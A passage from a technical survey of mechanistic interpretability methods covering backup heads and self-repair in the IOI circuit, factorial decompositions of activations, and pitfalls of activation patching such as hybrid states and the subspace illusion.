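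Self-repair makes a component's NIE smaller than its own contribution to the output. This can happen because a second component takes over the same function, because later activations are rescaled, or because other components suppress the output less. A search for backups has to distinguish the first cause from the other two.

### Finding backups by removing the name movers

Gong and colleagues searched for the IOI backup heads with a method they call conditional co-ablation, which scores each head by how much its effect grows once a set of known heads is removed. They measure an effect by the variance of the logit changes over the whole vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, so a change shared equally by all tokens adds nothing to the measured effect.

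Suppose two tokens each have a probability of one half. If ablating a head changes their logit difference by 0.2, the effect is 0.01. If ablating it changes the logit difference by 0.6 once the known set is removed, the effect is 0.09, and the head's score is the difference between the two effects, 0.08. A head whose ablation has the same effect with and without the known set scores zero.

The test used 96 IOI prompts for each of four random seeds. The known set was the three name movers, and the default ablation replaced outputs with zeros. The aim was to rank the eight documented backups above the other 133 heads. Gong and colleagues report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so chance is 0.5.

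| Score | Information used | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | Intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP\*, with gradients blocked layer by layer | Intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers | Damaged model | 0.758 |
| Growth in the AtP\* score | Both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |

Comparing 0.941 with 0.665 is somewhat unfair because AtP\* was not given the identities of the name mover heads. Comparing 0.941 with 0.758 is fairer, and shows that subtracting the intact effect matters most. The gradient version does almost as well, so the benefit comes from comparing the two states and hardly depends on exact ablation.

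Despite its high ROC-AUC, the ranking also had errors at the top, where only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were documented backups. Ranking heads by how closely their activity followed the name movers' activity, without any ablation, gave a ROC-AUC of 0.93.

The labels favour methods like conditional co-ablation, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups partly by their effect once the name movers were removed. To check this, Gong and colleagues built a second reference set using only the intact model. It contained five heads, including three documented backups, that attended to the right name and copied it but contributed little to the output. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set and single ablation scored 0.444, so the result doesn't depend entirely on how the labels were made.

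### Control sets and frozen backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three important heads would make others matter more. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. On new prompts, removing these sets gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40, compared with about 0.94 for the name movers. Removing the documented S-inhibition heads gave 0.688. The score therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much their removal damages the model.

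They also tested layer normalisation by holding its divisors at their values from the intact run in every ablated run. The backups kept 81% of their growth and the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983. So rescaling accounts for little of the backups' growth and mostly adds noise from other heads.

Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. To see what made up for the loss, the researchers measured each group's direct contribution to the difference:

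| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The documented backup heads tripled their contribution, but the other heads gained slightly more in total. Part of the other heads' gain probably comes from the negative name movers, since L10H7 stops being harmful when the name movers are ablated. Backup heads would then account for only about half of the repair.

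The freezing test supports the same conclusion. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and fixed eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads could not respond to the removal. The further loss in logit difference measures how much of the repair depended on their response.

| Frozen heads | Further loss | Documented backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| The documented backups | 0.57 | 8 |
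| Top 8 by conditional co-ablation | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top 8 by effect after removal only | 0.03 | 1 |
| Top 8 by AtP\* | 1.36 | 0 |
| Top 8 by similar activity | 1.97 | 3 |
| Random heads | 0.27 | 0.25 on average |

The heads found by conditional co-ablation contribute to the repair. But freezing the AtP\* set, which includes no documented backup, causes a larger loss, so the test can't show that a set consists of backups. Freezing a negative name mover would also cause a loss, because it would keep suppressing "Mary" as strongly as before. When the researchers chose heads by their change in direct contribution, the set repeatedly included L10H7, and freezing it caused a loss of 1.62.

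For this reason, they also compared the effects of ablating each set together with the name movers. The set from conditional co-ablation came much closer than the AtP\* set or the set with similar activity to matching the documented backups' effects on the logit difference and output probabilities.

### Other models and other heads

No other model has documented backups, so Gong and colleagues used a less direct test on eight models from the Pythia, GPT-Neo, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads, then the ten heads ranked highest by a given method, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing a repeated sequence. Across the eight models, removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing random heads.

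These results are weaker evidence about backups than the IOI results. AtP\* averaged slightly higher than conditioning over the model families (6.86 compared with 6.70), and single ablation beat conditioning in three of the eight models, by almost a factor of two in GPT-Neo. Heads that do a lot of damage when ablated may also have been important all along, rather than acting as backups. The results therefore do not show that conditioning is better on induction than scores that need less compute.

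A further test in GPT-2 small used four different known sets, each with three prompt formats. The score correlated positively with how much repair each head carried in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Conditional co-ablation is well supported for the name movers and their backups, but only weakly as a general measure of repair.

### Group interactions as terms in a prediction

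Another approach is to fit an equation to many joint interventions and ask which interaction terms improve its predictions. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, treats interpretability experiments as a problem of reconstructing hidden quantities from partial measurements, much as a medical scanner reconstructs an image from many projections. The basic equation is:

measured responses = A × component effects + error

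Each row of A records which components one intervention changed and by how much. Changing one component at a time measures each effect separately, while changing several at once measures weighted sums of their effects. The separate effects can be recovered from these sums if there are enough different rows. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, 12 joint measurements were enough to predict the effects of new interventions well (R² of 0.935), even though there were 32 possible effects, because four of them accounted for nearly all of the total.

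An equation of this kind has no interaction term, so interactions end up in the error, and more measurements of the same kind won't help. Erramilli adds a column for each pair of components, equal to the product of their settings, and checks whether the larger equation predicts interventions that were not used to fit it. This check is essential because columns can coincide. For instance, if every experiment that ablates A also ablates B, the column for A is identical to the column for the pair, and no fitting method can separate A's own effect from the interaction.

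An error in the simple equation doesn't always mean that components interact. In the same small transformer, gradient estimates overpredicted the effects of large interventions. Multiplying all the estimates by one fitted number raised the R² on new interventions from 0.818 to 0.960, without any pair terms.

In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, Erramilli tested three interactions between groups of heads. The measurements reproduced the backup behaviour, but the interaction between the name movers and the negative name movers helped most in predicting the effects of new interventions. This agrees with the change in L10H7 from −1.25 to 0.27 and further suggests that reduced opposition is a large part of self-repair in this circuit. For refusal in Qwen 2.5 7B, an equation without interactions already reached an R² of 0.983, and adding pair terms brought no detectable improvement. Other components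 or stronger interventions might still interact.

### Do the two studies of backup heads disagree?

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found almost no interaction between the name movers and three of the four backups that most resemble them. Gong and colleagues found a strong block of interactions between the name movers and the backups. The two studies measured different things:

| | Vaidvanathan and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
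|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Activations from a matched pABC prompt | Zeros |
| Prompts | 1,000 from the original IOI generator | 96 per seed, from one template |
| Output | Logit difference | All logits for ranking heads, logit difference for joint ablations |
| Interaction | Each backup with the three name movers as a group, with its sign | Pairs of heads by size only, and all eleven heads together |

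Grouping the heads resolves most of the disagreement. In the second study, ablating the name movers reduced performance by 0.28, ablating the backups reduced it by 0.30, and ablating both groups reduced it by 1.30, so the interaction between the groups is 0.72. In the first study, the eight backups' separate cross-interactions with the name movers add up to 1.06, about four fifths of which comes from L10H2 and L11H2. The two groups can therefore interact strongly even though L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 have almost no interaction with the name movers.

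Removing the name movers also raises the average effect of a single backup on the logit difference in both studies, from 0.05 to 0.10 with zeros and from 0.06 to 0.19 with pABC activations. If anything, the study that reports the missing interactions finds the larger average.

The choice of output could explain any remaining difference for particular heads. By Gong and colleagues' measure, less than 1% of each backup's effect lies in the direction that separates the two names. A head could therefore score highly by changing the probabilities of other words, while its effect on the logit difference stays the same.

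The type of ablation matters less for the ranking. Using averages, random activations from other prompts or Gaussian noise instead of zeros kept the ROC-AUC between 0.941 and 0.974. But none of these is the same as using a matched pABC prompt. The ranking also can't be used to tell whether any individual interaction changes sign.

The published results don't conflict, but they raise doubts about calling L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 backups. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their direct effects on the output after removing the name movers, using a 2% threshold they called arbitrary. Cross-interactions compare total effects before and after the removal. A head could write more strongly to the output after the removal and still have the same total effect if later heads counteract the change. Measuring signed interactions for each head, with both replacements on the same prompts, would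 show whether these three heads compensate for anything.

### Overdetermined and preempted causes

Philosophers have long known that removing one cause at a time can give the wrong answer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies their examples to neural networks. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it, the effect is overdetermined. Removing either rock changes nothing, so by this test neither broke the bottle. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption.

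Conditioning works well for preemption because once researchers know the first cause, they can remove it and see what takes over, as Gong's search did with the name movers. Conditioning works less well for overdetermination because neither cause stands out, so researchers don't know which to remove first. Testing every pair would still miss sets of three redundant causes. Denoising is more useful for overdetermination, as it is for an OR circuit, so Mueller recommends activating components where they are normally inactive as well as ablating them where they are active.

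It isn't clear how common true overdetermination is. In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and suggested that components with similar roles usually add to each other, so that each has a measurable effect of its own. MLPs 1 and 2 in the greater-than task seem to work this way, since they overlap but ablating either one still substantially reduces performance. The MLP layers in the IOI task are a better candidate for overdetermination because most of them matter little separately but are essential together, though that experiment doesn't distinguish simultaneous causes from backups. Freezing the second component's output while ablating the first could sometimes distinguish them. This does more damage than ablation alone if the second component normally compensates by changing its output, but makes no difference if both were already contributing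 fully.

Mueller also warns that causal dependence is not always transitive, so A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. For example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and survives because they ducked. But the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive, since without it there would have been no danger.

The four-run decomposition describes this case well. Let the factual input be the boulder, the counterfactual input no boulder, and the component the act of ducking, with an output of 1 if the hiker survives:

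| | No boulder | Boulder |
|---|---|---|
| Hiker doesn't duck | 1 | 0 |
| Hiker ducks | 1 | 1 |

The total effect of zero is the sum of a PDE of −1 and an INT of +1. The boulder would kill the hiker if nothing else changed, but ducking prevents this. Conditioning gives the same result, because removing the boulder saves the hiker's life if the hiker can't duck. In both cases, the researcher has to know about the ducking first.

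A causal chain from A through B to C is transitive if B lies on every path from A to C and A can bring about every value of B. Mueller argues that single neurons, heads and features will rarely meet these conditions, because so many other paths bypass them. Methods that keep only components with a clear effect on the final output may therefore leave out the steps that produced an important intermediate result.

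The remedy is to measure effects on that intermediate result directly. An earlier study of Pythia-70M found a feature in layer 3 that helps continue sequences such as "1, 2, 3", but its circuit did not show what activates that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the output instead of the logit difference. This revealed a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. Conditioning on a removed set would not have revealed these steps, because it still measures every effect at the model's final output. However, keeping every local cause makes a circuit grow quickly. This circuit also included features for numbered citations, which may reflect the chosen text more than how the model counts.

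## Varying several input factors and splitting the activations

To complete an IOI sentence, the model has to compare the names, and the result depends on several words at once. A single pair of prompts is poorly suited to finding where the network stores this result, because a change in the activation between the two prompts could come from the changed word itself or from its relation to the other words.

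In a factorial design, the researcher chooses two or more properties of the input, called factors, and runs the network on every combination of their values. Each activation is then split into a mean, a main effect for each factor and an interaction term for each combination of factors. Statisticians call this analysis of variance, or ANOVA. These interactions are between properties of the input, not between components, and finding them takes only ordinary runs without patching.

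### A 2×2 example with vectors

Suppose each prompt contains two numbers, each of them even or odd, and the activation has two entries. With invented values, the split is:

| Numbers | Activation | Mean | First number | Second number | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, even | (6, 5) | (3, 3) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Even, odd | (4, 1) | (3, 3) | (2, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Odd, even | (2, 1) | (3, 3) | (−2, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, −2) |
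| Odd, odd | (0, 5) | (3, 3) | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 2) |

The mean is the average of all four activations. The two activations with an even first number average (5, 3), and subtracting the mean gives (2, 0), the main effect of an even first number. The interaction is what remains of an activation after subtracting the mean and both main effects. It is (0, 2) when the sum of the two numbers is even and (0, −2) when the sum is odd, so the activation encodes the sum's parity, which cannot be determined from either number alone.

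The activations lie at an average squared distance of 9 from the mean. The first number accounts for 4 of this, the second for 1 and the interaction for 4.

A probe could read the parity perfectly from these activations, but later layers might not use it. To test whether they do, the researcher subtracts the interaction vector and runs the rest of the network. This turns (6, 5) into (6, 3), and the second entry becomes 3 on every prompt. The output changes if later layers get the parity from that entry, and stays the same if they use only the first entry. Subtracting the vector works like a mean ablation of one term, since each term averages to zero over the prompts. The researcher can also keep only the mean and the interaction, which turns (6, 5) into (3, 5) and removes the separate effect of each number.

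### What the terms measure

*Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) reviews the theory behind this split, which goes back to Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. Any function of independent inputs splits into such terms, which are orthogonal on average, so their variances add up to the total variance.

A factor can have a main effect of zero and still affect the output. In one of Gao and Zhao's examples, the output is the product of two inputs, each −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first input alone is statistically unrelated to the output, yet flipping its sign always flips the sign of the output. The whole effect comes from the interaction between the two inputs, as it does for parity.

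The four-run formula for INT, applied to the four activations in the table, gives (6, 5) − (4, 1) − (2, 1) + (0, 5) = (0, 8), which is four times the interaction vector. INT and the interaction term use different conventions for sign and size, but they contain the same information when there are two factors with two values each.

The theory also shows that changing only one factor in a pair always combines that factor's main effect with its interactions. For example, if we redraw only the first number at random, it changes half the time, and each change moves the activation by a squared distance of 32, so the average squared change is 16. Half of that is 8, the sum of the first number's main effect (4) and the interaction (4).

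These results require the factors to be independent. A researcher can guarantee this by using every combination of factors equally often, but the combinations are rarely so balanced in ordinary text. If most prompts contained two even or two odd numbers, the main effects would be correlated and the separate variances would no longer sum to the total variance. Gao and Zhao extend the method to dependent inputs by describing how the inputs cause one another, which requires assumptions that aren't needed with a complete set of prompts.

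### Adding months in Llama 3.1-8B

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a factorial design in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* to study a task with an unstated intermediate result. In a typical prompt, a conference is scheduled between January 13 and March 13, which is the same length of time as between May 13 and another date. The prompt ends where the model should supply "July". If A, B and C are the three months in the prompt, the model has to work out the gap from A to B and add it to C.

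Three months with 12 choices each give 1,728 combinations. The researchers ran all of them for each of ten versions of the prompt, which had the same number of tokens but differed in the person's name, the word for the event and the day of the month. A fourth month would have raised the number of combinations to 20,736, so the computation needed grows quickly as months are added.

The main model was Llama 3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0. The right month was its most probable next token on 62.2% of prompts and among its top three on 85.4%. Three months guessed at random would include the right one 25% of the time. The model's figures exclude prompts in which two of the months are the same, because they produced unusually large interaction vectors.

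After each layer, the researchers split the residual stream at the last token into eight terms:

activation = mean + A + B + C + AB + BC + CA + ABC

To get the AB vector for January and March, for instance, they averaged the activations over all 12 values of C, then subtracted the overall mean and the main effects of A and B. Each month occurs equally often with every gap, so neither A nor B alone gives information about the gap, and a record of it has to appear in the AB term. Likewise, any two months occur equally often with every answer, so a record of the answer has to appear in the ABC term.

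The AB term could depend on the two months in some way other than through the gap between them. To check, Arora and colleagues grouped the AB vectors by gap, averaged each group, and calculated how much of the term's variance the averages retained. With random vectors, the averages would retain about 9%. In the middle layers, AB depended strongly on the gap from A to B, and BC and CA depended just as clearly on their own gaps. The ABC term had little structure until layers 17 and 18, where it began to vary with the answer. Its share of the activation's variance rose sharply in those layers, while AB's share was falling from its peak at layer 15.

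### Removing an interaction or keeping it alone

To test which of these terms the model uses, the researchers changed the last token's activation at one layer and let the model finish running. They subtracted a single interaction vector in one experiment and kept only that vector and the mean in the other. They plotted top-three accuracy for each layer but did not list the values, so the table describes the curves.

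| Term | After removing it | After keeping only it and the mean |
|---|---|---|
| AB | Accuracy falls most at layers 15 to 17 | Accuracy holds until about layer 17, then falls sharply |
| ABC | Accuracy falls sharply from layer 18, and almost to chance near the last layers | From layer 18, accuracy is higher than in the intact model |
| BC | Accuracy barely changes at any layer | Accuracy falls sharply from about layer 15 |
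| CA | Accuracy barely changes at any layer | Accuracy falls sharply from about layer 15 |

The model therefore relies on the gap from A to B in the middle layers and on the three-way combination afterwards. Keeping only AB at layer 15 removes C from the last token's activation but does not reduce accuracy, presumably because later layers can still read C from its position in the prompt, where the researchers changed nothing. By layer 18, keeping only AB no longer preserves accuracy.

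This recovery makes the results in earlier layers harder to interpret. Before layer 17, keeping ABC gives about the same accuracy as keeping the mean alone, because the model can recompute the removed terms. If removing a term in an early layer doesn't lower accuracy, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the term.

BC and CA are the clearest case of interactions that are present but unused. In the second experiment, keeping only AB removes both of them, and accuracy still holds at layer 15. So they are unlikely to be compensating for each other when only one is removed, as redundant heads do.

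Control prompts suggest why the unused terms exist. In one, the researchers named all three months but asked only for the month after C. In another, they listed three talks and asked for the date of the second. The pairwise terms still depended strongly on the gaps between months, although they made up only a small part of the activation. The ABC term was negligible. Mentioning several months together may therefore be enough to produce a record of their gaps, while the record of the answer appears only when the task requires it.

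### Changing the stored relation

Removing a vector can show that later layers depend on it without showing that they use it to determine the gap. To test whether they do, Arora and colleagues used steering. They subtracted the average AB vector for the current gap and added the average AB vector for another gap, such as one four months longer. If the model gets the gap from this term, that change should move the answer from July to November. Steering with AB pushed the answer towards the target month most strongly at layers 15 to 17, and steering with the averages from the ABC term had the stronger effect from layer 18.

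They also removed AB at layer 15 and split the activations of all later layers again. The ABC term no longer rose at layer 18, and its share of the variance stayed well below normal through the final layer. This is good evidence that the model builds the answer from the earlier record of the gap.

The record is partly independent of the subject matter. The researchers took AB vectors from prompts about hours of the day and inserted them into the prompts about months, matching positions in the two cycles. This recovered much of the accuracy lost by removing the original vectors. Inserting month vectors into the hour prompts lowered accuracy below the intact model's, so the two representations aren't interchangeable. ABC vectors transferred less reliably, but did better after the researchers rotated them to match the directions used for the other subject.

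The experiments covered seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, and also weekdays and musical notes. In every case, the damage from removing AB occurred in earlier layers than the damage from removing ABC, though the change was more gradual in the Gemma models.

Keeping only ABC surprisingly raises accuracy, and Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the other terms interfere with the answer in the last few layers. For example, the main effect of C might favour repeating C. Keeping only ABC isn't a practical way to improve the model, since calculating one prompt's ABC vector requires running the model on all 1,728 combinations.

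### Two timers in the same text

The month task forces the model to combine its inputs. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) studies two variables that the model doesn't need to combine. The documents written for the study consist of short sentences, and they switch between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. The variables are two timers, which count the sentences since the last language switch and since the last topic change. The analysis covers three values of each timer, which gives nine combinations.

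In ten models, they averaged the middle-layer activations for each combination and split these nine averages into a mean, two main effects and an interaction. The interaction accounted for 10.1% of the variance on average. Two comparisons help to interpret this number:

| Data | Average interaction share |
|---|---|
| Real timer values | 10.1% |
| Simulated data in which the timers add exactly | 5.2% |
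| Shuffled timer values | About 50% |

Sampling error alone produces 5.2%, so roughly half of the measured interaction may be noise. Nine averages can differ from their mean in eight independent ways. Each timer accounts for two of these and the interaction accounts for four, which is why shuffling gives 50%.

A test on new documents also favours an additive model. A model with only the two main effects explained 81.0% of the variance among the new averages, while using all nine original averages as predictions explained 78.2%. Including the estimated interaction therefore usually made predictions worse.

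Activations can store two timers additively even if the timers share some directions. Each timer's three averages span a plane, and the two planes overlap more than unrelated planes would. Even so, removing the language timer's plane lowered a newly trained probe's accuracy on that timer from 90% to 43% (chance is 33%), while removing the topic timer's plane lowered it only to 89%. Accuracy on the topic timer started at only 49%, and removing that timer's own plane lowered it to 40%.

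Whether the models use these records is much less clear. Moving an activation from one timer value's average towards another's changed the probe's reading to the new value in 94.2% of cases. Zhang and Marin-Llobet then compared the probabilities that the models gave to English and German versions of the same next sentence. The switching schedule affected these probabilities in all ten models. But changing the stored language timer from 1 to 2 had no consistent effect beyond that of an equally large change to the topic timer. The difference between the two effects averaged −0.005 and was positive in only five models.

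Successfully changing a probe's reading is therefore not evidence that the model uses the information being probed. The probe reads the edited activation itself, whereas the output depends on what later layers do with it. This null result is also limited, because the researchers tested the effect of only one change of value on the output, at one token in one layer. The model could still recover the timing from earlier sentences.

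### Formality and emotion

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) reports an interaction between formality and emotion, but the evidence is weak. Claflin trained an auxiliary network to capture products of learned features in OpenLLaMA-3B, then chose the one of the network's 7,500 secondary features that responded most strongly to the four combinations of formal or informal and emotional or neutral text. Fixing this feature at different values changed the model's logits for a set of words, and Claflin reported an interaction between formality and emotion (p = 0.027).

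Each of the four cells in that final test was a group of just three output words, such as "perhaps", "therefore" and "consequently", so an interaction between the groups could come from peculiarities of individual words. The interactions were also tiny, at 0.0001 to 0.0007, and Claflin reports no correction for testing several settings. The experiment gives little reason to think that the model itself combines formality and emotion through this feature.

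### Repeated names during training

A factorial design can also test a proposed mechanism directly at the output. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied an early stage of training at which Pythia models do worse than chance on the IOI task. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred "Mary" to the repeated name "John" on 31.7% of prompts, even though its general ability to predict text was still improving.

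One possible explanation is that the model notices the match between the two mentions of "John" and gives the name an extra boost. Dahiya and Blondin tested this by varying whether a name appeared at the first subject position, the second, both or neither, and measuring its logit each time. They then applied the four-run formula for INT to these logits. An extra boost for a match should make the interaction positive. It was negative in all four models, each tested at its point of lowest accuracy:

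| Model | Interaction |
|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, trained separately | −1.250 |
| Pythia 160M | −1.052 |
| Pythia 410M | −0.803 |
| Pythia 1B | −0.335 |

For example, if a mention at either position alone raised the logit by 2, an interaction of −1.052 would mean that mentions at both positions raised it by about 2.95 instead of 4.

This rules out amplification as the main explanation. A larger effect in the opposite direction could still be hiding a small boost, since the interaction is the sum of both. Attention produces one such opposing effect, because a head that splits a fixed amount of attention between two copies of a name won't copy the name twice as strongly.

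The researchers found better evidence for a simpler account, in which some heads copy the repeated name before the model has learned to suppress it. In the released 160M model, replacing the outputs of 21 such heads with averages from prompts without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.80 in favour of the right answer. When the researchers changed the name that the heads read at the first mention, the heads supported the new name instead.

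The model does record that a name has been repeated. Dahiya and Blondin found a direction in the activation at the second mention that separates repeated from unrepeated names. If this record caused the wrong preference, removing it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0% when they subtracted the direction once, and to 23.0% when they subtracted four times as much. Removing random directions, or a direction fitted to shuffled labels, changed little. The record of repetition therefore improved accuracy, contrary to the amplification account.

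## Replacement activations that distort the measured effects

PIE, NIE and INT all depend on patched runs that take a component from one prompt and its bypass from another. No prompt produces this mixture, so the network may behave in ways it never does on real text. The risk is greater when researchers patch a trained direction instead of a whole component, because training can find the mixtures with the largest effects.

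### Hybrid states

Suppose that on every real input, a component and its bypass are either both on or both off. The output is 1 when the bypass is on and 0 when it is off, and a later neuron adds 3 if the component is on while the bypass is off. This neuron never fires in an ordinary run. Denoising the component turns it on while the bypass is off, so the neuron fires and the output is 3. Noising the component doesn't make the neuron fire, so the output stays at 1. PIE is therefore 3, PDE is 1 and INT is −3, although the total effect is only 1. A researcher might conclude that the component has a large effect and that the bypass duplicates it, but the component has no effect in ordinary runs, so the NIE of zero is correct. If the neuron fired only when the component was off and the bypass was on, noising would give the misleading result instead.

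Such mixtures are hard to avoid for geometric reasons. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, consider natural activations that fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1 and is centered at the origin, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. They prove that patching enough pairs will produce a point outside the natural set unless that set is a box aligned with the patched coordinates. Replacing one head's output while keeping the others can also produce an unnatural combination, even if every head's output is natural by itself.

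A hybrid run can change the output more than replacing the whole input does. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) copied the residual stream at the adjective and verb from one film review into another with the opposite sentiment. In Pythia-410M, this produced 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15, so changing the rest of the prompt as well must move the output partway back. Pythia-410M was the only one of the seven models they tested that behaved this way.

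Hybrid states can also be informative. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) exchanged the first two names in IOI prompts, which leaves the right answer unchanged. They then replaced GPT-2 small's residual stream at the last word after layer 8 with its value from the exchanged prompt. This lowered the logit difference by 123.6% on average, enough to favour the wrong name, because the replacement carried a signal to avoid a position that now held the correct name.

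The total effect in this experiment is about zero. Given a normal logit difference of 3.5, INT is about 8.7 logits if both orders of the names behave alike. This large interaction describes normal operation, because name movers always combine a position signal with the names' locations. Only the disagreement between the two is artificial. An interaction from a hybrid run is therefore more credible when researchers can trace it to an operation that the network also performs on real prompts.

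### The subspace illusion

A feature may correspond to a direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component. To patch a direction v, a researcher replaces only the part of the activation that lies along it:

patched activation = original activation + (donor's value along v − original value along v) × v

The donor is the run that supplies the new value, and v has length 1. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains v until the patch changes the output as intended.

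Patching along a direction v changes the output only if the activations differ along v between the prompts and a change along v can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues showed that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. Activations vary between prompts along a disconnected direction, but later layers don't use that variation. A change along a dormant direction would affect the output, but activations hardly vary along it between prompts. A direction halfway between the two has both properties.

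Their example is a small network that copies its input x. Its three hidden activations are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. So h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant and h₃ carries the signal. The table shows what happens when the original input is 1 and the donor's input is 5.

| What is patched | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
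| h₂ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₃ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The donor differs from the original by 4 along h₁. Patching the halfway direction transfers part of this difference, but it has to change h₁ and h₂ equally, so both rise by 2. No real input gives h₂ a value of 2. The later weight of 2 doubles the rise in h₂, which adds 4 to the output and brings it to 5, as if the patch had transferred x.

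Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the IOI task. They trained one direction in the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream after it, both at the last word, to carry the position of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP. The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but adds only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected.

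| What is patched | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

For the residual stream, "connected" means the part that the three name movers' queries can read. With only the connected part, the stream direction keeps most of its effect, while the MLP direction loses most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP activation even helps the model slightly. Patching along the learned direction also makes the MLP write a strong position signal that is nearly absent in ordinary runs. A similar search found an even stronger direction after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with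 random ones, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP had learned.

In GPT-2 XL, patching the MLP activation along certain directions changed a recalled fact, although patching the whole activation did very little. The weight edits that Meng and colleagues used to change facts are also nearly equivalent, in layers 20 to 35, to interventions along one direction. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model stores the fact in the edited layer.

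### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. Their main objection is that the test of removing the disconnected part also rejects good directions. In the small network, h₃ carries the signal, but it also has a disconnected part, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. They calculate that the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5 when that part is removed.

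This calculation uses the remaining vector at its shortened length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues patch the direction it spans, which requires rescaling the vector to length 1 and gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would strengthen their argument, but for h₃ it removes the discrepancy. The halfway direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without it, so neither version of the test singles out the halfway direction. A network with one output number has only one connected direction, so every candidate reduces to it.

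Still, having a disconnected part doesn't by itself show that a direction is misleading. Activations from real inputs usually vary in both connected and disconnected directions, so a direction that represents a feature well will often have a disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the MLP direction has almost no effect, since it changed the preferred name on only 4.2% of prompts. They note that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 can count as a fall of about 50% in the logit difference. But the normal logit difference here is about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.6 logits. That is a large effect for one direction in a layer that contributes almost nothing as a whole.

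Critics of Makelov and colleagues have a stronger case on factual recall, where the team trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may simply force the donor's answer. This objection doesn't apply to the IOI direction, which the team tested on new names and sentence templates.

The groups agree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, directions in the residual stream changed the answer as intended on about 70% of prompts, and directions in the MLP did so on 4%. The two groups still disagree, partly about what an explanation should cover. A direction that works only through a dormant route shows something the network can do, but not what it does on the prompts under study. A decomposition of the total effect on those prompts is meant to measure what the network does, so Makelov and colleagues' warning is right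 for that purpose.

They acknowledge that the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel, and that their interpretation assumes heads and MLP layers are meaningful units. In the toy network, rotating the hidden activations makes the halfway direction the natural carrier of the signal, so the whole-MLP result is better evidence than that example.

### Learned directions that exceed the whole state

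Tanyel and Ayvaz compare learned directions with whole-state patching, which copies the entire residual stream at one location and requires no training. If a learned direction has a larger effect than the whole state at the same location, the rest of the state must be shifting the output in the opposite direction.

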